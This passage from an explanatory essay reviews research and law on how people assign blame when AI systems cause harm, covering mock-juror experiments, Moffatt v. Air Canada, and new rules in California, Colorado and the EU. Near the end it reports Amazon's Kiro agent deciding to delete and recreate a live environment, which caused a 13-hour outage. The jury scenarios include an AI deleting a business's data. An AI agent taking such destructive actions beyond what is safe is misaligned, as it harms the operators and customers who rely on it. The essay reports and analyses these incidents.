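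In one experiment, the team had falsified clients' financial information. Participants rated the worker's responsibility at 65.6 when the teammate was an AI and 51.4 when it was human. The results were similar when the error was only wrong file numbers. In another experiment, participants imagined being the worker and also rated themselves as more responsible with an AI teammate (47.8) than with a human one (40.8).

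Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the worker had much more freedom to act than an AI teammate, but only slightly more than a human one. In a statistical model, this gap in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average difference. In a separate experiment, the mental abilities participants attributed to the teammate did not account for the effect.

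The contrast between autonomy and mental abilities is less clear than it appears. Participants rated autonomy just after dividing the responsibility, using the same kind of slider between the same two team members. They rated mental abilities on a different scale, for the teammate alone. Someone who had just put the responsibility slider near the worker may have put the autonomy slider there too, which would make autonomy look more important than it is.

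Nyilasy and colleagues' results need not contradict Carro and Lagnado's, because the two studies make different comparisons. The human gets more responsibility in one study, and the AI gets more blame in the other. Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with its user in a single story where participants knew which of them had chosen the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a worker who had an AI teammate with a worker who had a human one, when nobody knew whose mistake it was.

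The role-swap study comes closest to making both comparisons, and it shows how the results are compatible. People blame an AI less than a human for the same conduct, so when an AI replaces a human teammate, they hold the remaining human more responsible. But if they learn that the AI chose the harmful means itself, they can still blame the AI more than they blame a user who asked for something harmless.

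In the 1995 study, by contrast, the level of human involvement did not significantly affect blame on the computer. However, Friedman and Millett varied who oversaw the system, not who chose the harmful act. The same computer error caused the harm in every case, and nobody had ordered it. If blame depends on who chose the act, adding a supervisor might well make no difference.

Friedman and Millett's measurements were also less sensitive. They recorded the amount of blame only for the students who blamed the computer at all, at most six people. Carro and Lagnado had over 50 people in each version rate blame from 0 to 100, so they could detect changes that the 1995 interviews would have missed. But they recruited from the general public through an online panel, as did Lima's and Nyilasy's teams, so none of these experiments shows how computer science students would answer today.

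### Does a humanlike machine attract more blame?

Early robot experiments give some support to Friedman and Kahn's warning that people will blame machines that imitate humans. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested the effect of a robot's appearance by changing the drawing beside a story. In the story, a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Depending on the version, a repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanlike robot or an AI system without a robot body must decide whether to divert it. The text is identical for the two robots.

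In the first experiment, with 633 participants, people who read a neutrally worded version blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing (47.9 against 27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31.4 against 24.0). The pattern for the humanlike robot resembled the repairman's, which suggests that people held that robot to more human standards.

This is weak evidence that appearance matters. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = .11). The difference between the mechanical robot and the repairman did not reappear in a second experiment with 941 participants, and in a third with 423 it fell just short of significance (p = .08). Even if the effect is real, it concerns which decision people blame a robot for, not how much they blame it overall.

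The third experiment also suggests that having any robot body may matter more than having a humanlike one. Among participants who saw a picture, 45% refused to treat the bodiless AI as something one can blame, compared with 26% for the robots. The first two experiments found no such difference.

Personal details seem to have a somewhat clearer effect. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 163 people about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as giving high-status hospital staff priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read only about "an artificial intelligence." Others read about an AI described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI's fault at an average of 3.0 with the personal details and 2.4 without them. Their average rating of the company's fault was also slightly higher with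 the details (6.0 against 5.6).

In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people divided responsibility for an incident in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They assigned the AI 10.2% of the responsibility when it was named Tony and described as liking to play the guitar, compared with 5.8% when it had no personality. The company's share was 23.2% with Tony and 29.5% without. Joo takes this as an early sign that companies could use humanlike AI as a scapegoat.

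There are several reasons to doubt this:

- Joo used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of .04 and .045. The usual two-tailed tests would give values between .08 and .09, above the standard threshold.
- The shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra responsibility for Tony had to come from someone else. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company did not benefit.
- The story said that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. Participants may have been responding to this description of its abilities and not to its name or hobby.

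The last point may also explain why Joo found that perceived mind matters while Nyilasy and colleagues did not. Joo's measure of mind includes whether the AI can make intentional decisions, which is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues call autonomy. A 2026 study of mock jurors found only a weak link between blaming an AI and seeing it as humanlike.

Humanlike design may therefore increase blame on a machine, but probably not by much. Tay's personal details raised the fault people assigned to the AI by about 11% of the scale. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, letting the AI choose the harmful means raised its blame by about 26%. The comparison is rough because the stories and scales differ. Still, it suggests that removing a system's name or face would change whom people blame less than showing them who decided what.

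## Who answers for the harm when a machine is blamed

In 1994, a year before Friedman and Millett's paper, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that blaming the computer lets people escape accountability. Someone who has found one explanation for an error tends to underestimate the part people played in it.

Nissenbaum wrote that some people blame a computer to dodge responsibility, while others honestly cannot tell who is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a computer takes over a job that a human used to answer for. If a bank replaces its loan adviser with a program and nobody decides who is now responsible for bad loans, then nobody will be responsible for them. Nissenbaum wanted people to assign responsibility without waiting to learn whether computers really make decisions or have intentions. Her argument for finding a responsible human would therefore hold even if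 Searle's critics were right.

Her main example resembles the radiation scenario in the 1995 study. Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. The causes included programming errors, a faulty switch, an overconfident safety analysis and careless practice at some clinics. The designers had also left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had. Because so many people contributed, no one person had both made the crucial decision and directly caused the harm, which makes it convenient to blame the computer.

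Two later ideas describe different problems with assigning responsibility. Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap" (2004) arises when a machine that learns does harm that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" (2019) is the position of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

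### Blame as a clue

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, because they lack intention, moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. They also agree that blaming a system can shield the people behind it. But they think institutions are wrong to dismiss public blame as irrational, since it can show where something failed. They describe three types:

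- Ignorance: people blame the system because they don't understand how it reached its result. This suggests that its designers should have made it easier to understand.
- Diminished control: people complain that the system overruled them or that they could not intervene. This suggests that an organisation has handed over too much authority to the machine.
- Condemnation: people think that the outcome crossed a moral line, for example by putting lives at risk. This calls into question the standards by which people designed the system and put it to use.

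Their opening case is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Friedman and Kahn had imagined much the same problem with APACHE, whose advice could in practice become the decision. A patient who complains that a computer overruled the doctor is expressing diminished control. Investigators could follow up on that complaint by checking how often the reviewers departed from the algorithm's prediction.

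In their opinion piece, Killoran and Park do not test whether each type of blame leads investigators to the right failure. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that it does. Many of Lima and colleagues' participants pointed only to the AI's decision, which doesn't identify any particular failure, and Carro and Lagnado shifted blame by describing the same AI differently. Public blame may therefore be a good reason to start an investigation, but it depends too much on how the story is told to decide the outcome.

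### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

Under current law an AI system is not a legal person, so unlike a human or an organisation, it cannot be sued or owe compensation. Jurors who blame the system have to assign its share of the fault elsewhere. Real verdicts don't show where, because courts never ask jurors to assign fault to an AI.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. They first taught them a simplified legal test of fault: an act counts if it was careless, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four written cases:

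- Fraudsters use AI to clone a woman's voice and fake her kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems follows a diet plan that a friend got from an AI.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI, which leaks it.
- An AI deletes a business's data.

Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that offered it. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases they judged, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did so more often in the two cases that Nguyen and colleagues had written so that the company contributed to the harm. The AI received some fault in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% about the lost data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet plan.

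One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." Nissenbaum worried that blaming the machine would let others escape responsibility in this way. Another participant gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the manuscript case, three participants had started with identical answers:

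| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Every share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take more, deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant in the last row had learned nothing new about anyone's conduct, yet the author's share of the fault rose from 10% to 25% and the company's fell by 10 points. Suppose the leak cost the author $100,000 and each party pays only for its own share. If the company took over the AI's fault, it would pay $55,000 and the author would recover $90,000 in total. Under the last division, the company would pay $30,000 and the author would recover $75,000.

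Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. Let *a* be the AI's original share, and let ΔV, ΔD and ΔU be the changes in the shares of the victim, deployer and user. The simpler measure counts as leakage whatever the deployer fails to absorb:

ΔV + ΔU = *a* − ΔD.

For the last participant, this is 15 + 10 = 25 points. The stricter measure allows for everyone's share growing in proportion. It multiplies each original share by 100/(100 − *a*), which gives 11.8% for the victim and 41.2% for the user, and counts only the excess over those figures. The last participant still shows leakage of about 17 points, but the participant in the row above shows none.

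Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. By the simpler measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the stricter measure, which excludes two judgments where participants had given the AI all the fault, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

Which measure is fairer depends on whether the AI is more like an employee or a bankrupt wrongdoer. An employer should take on an employee's whole share of the fault, as in one Pennsylvania case where a court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. When a wrongdoer is bankrupt, American law usually divides the missing share among the others in proportion to their own shares. The comparison with an employee seems better, because a company chooses to put an AI system to work but rarely chooses who else will injure its customers. By that standard, jurors often assigned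 the company too little of the fault. But someone who increases every share in proportion isn't trying to spare the company, so the stricter figure better shows how often people actively shift blame onto the victim or user.

The experiment has limits. Participants read short written cases and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate, which might correct some of the stranger divisions of fault. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Listing the AI among the parties may also have encouraged people to blame it. No comparison group divided the fault a second time without learning about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with that information.

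Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, the victim can collect full compensation from any defendant who is at fault, so it matters less if jurors shift blame to a user who has no money. The rule doesn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

One objection is that jurors might invent some fault for an innocent company so that it has to pay. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their fault percentages would translate into money. Some learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change who pays, such as joint and several liability. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed the threshold for such a change, compared with 3 of 131 among people who learned only proportional rules. One participant raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the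 threshold in that version, after wrongly assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe. The special rules increased findings that favoured the victim by about 4 percentage points, so the temptation exists but seems small.

### What courts and lawmakers have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the best-known attempt to deny responsibility for what a machine said. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

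Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

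The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, though people often attribute it to the airline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes a BBC article that does so. Air Canada's argument also covered human representatives, so it was less a theory of machine autonomy than a claim that the airline was not responsible for anyone who spoke on its behalf.

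The committee knew of no defendant who had escaped liability by arguing that an AI acted by itself, so the bill was a precaution. According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill stops people who developed, modified or used an AI from using this defense. The final text, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars the argument that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

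The law doesn't make companies automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove the case, and defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version because they feared it would exclude such evidence, but the enacted text expressly allows it. A company can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which comes close to Matthias's responsibility gap. It can also argue that the user or victim was careless, and Nguyen's mock jurors often shifted blame to them.

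Colorado has gone further for discrimination claims. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If someone sues under state law because such a decision was discriminatory, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with developers and how much with deployers. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, and using an automated system is no defence.

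The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The act would apply to the rejected job applicant in the 1995 interviews, but its rule on dividing fault would help the applicant only if the error was discriminatory. An applicant the computer rejected because of a wrong exam grade could ask for a correction and for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable," but would gain no new right to sue.

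The radiation scenario fits better with the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and lets the victim claim the full amount from any of several liable companies. Nissenbaum had recommended strict liability for consumer software in 1994, arguing that it compensates victims and gives producers a reason to take extraordinary care.

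The new rules cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".) ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Moffatt lost only money, so the directive would not have helped him.

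A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing such rules back.

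### Is it enough to point to a human?

Friedman and Millett advised designers to show through the system itself that a human is responsible. There is no evidence that their study influenced any of these rules. Most of the rules instead determine who pays after something has gone wrong, usually a company. Moffatt won even though the chatbot had not told anyone who was responsible for its answers.

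Colorado comes closest to the 1995 advice. Deployers there will have to notify people who interact with a covered system. After an unfavourable decision, they will have 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for human review. A rejected applicant will therefore know where to complain, but may not know who decided to rely on the system.

These rules can hold a company liable even if the public blames the machine. But what people believe still matters when jurors divide the fault, because a juror who blames the AI may later shift the AI's share of the fault to the victim.

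A company can also protect itself by blaming a human, as a dispute at Amazon illustrates. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, AWS. In one of them, according to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent that can act by itself, change a system in December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

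Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the interruption had affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected." It called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue."

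Amazon may be right that the permissions were the crucial mistake, and its reply does point to a human decision. But calling it "user error" blames only the person closest to the failure. Amazon also had a commercial reason to clear the tool, because it developed Kiro, sells it to customers and had set a target for 80% of its developers to use it weekly. Its remedy included mandatory peer review for changes to live systems. If the lack of this check contributed to the outage, the organisation shares the fault with the employee.

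In March, Amazon responded to another Financial Times report, this time about failures on its shopping site. It acknowledged that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed user error, though it admitted that its systems had let the error spread too far. Perhaps the engineer should have checked the advice, but it came from the AI tool.
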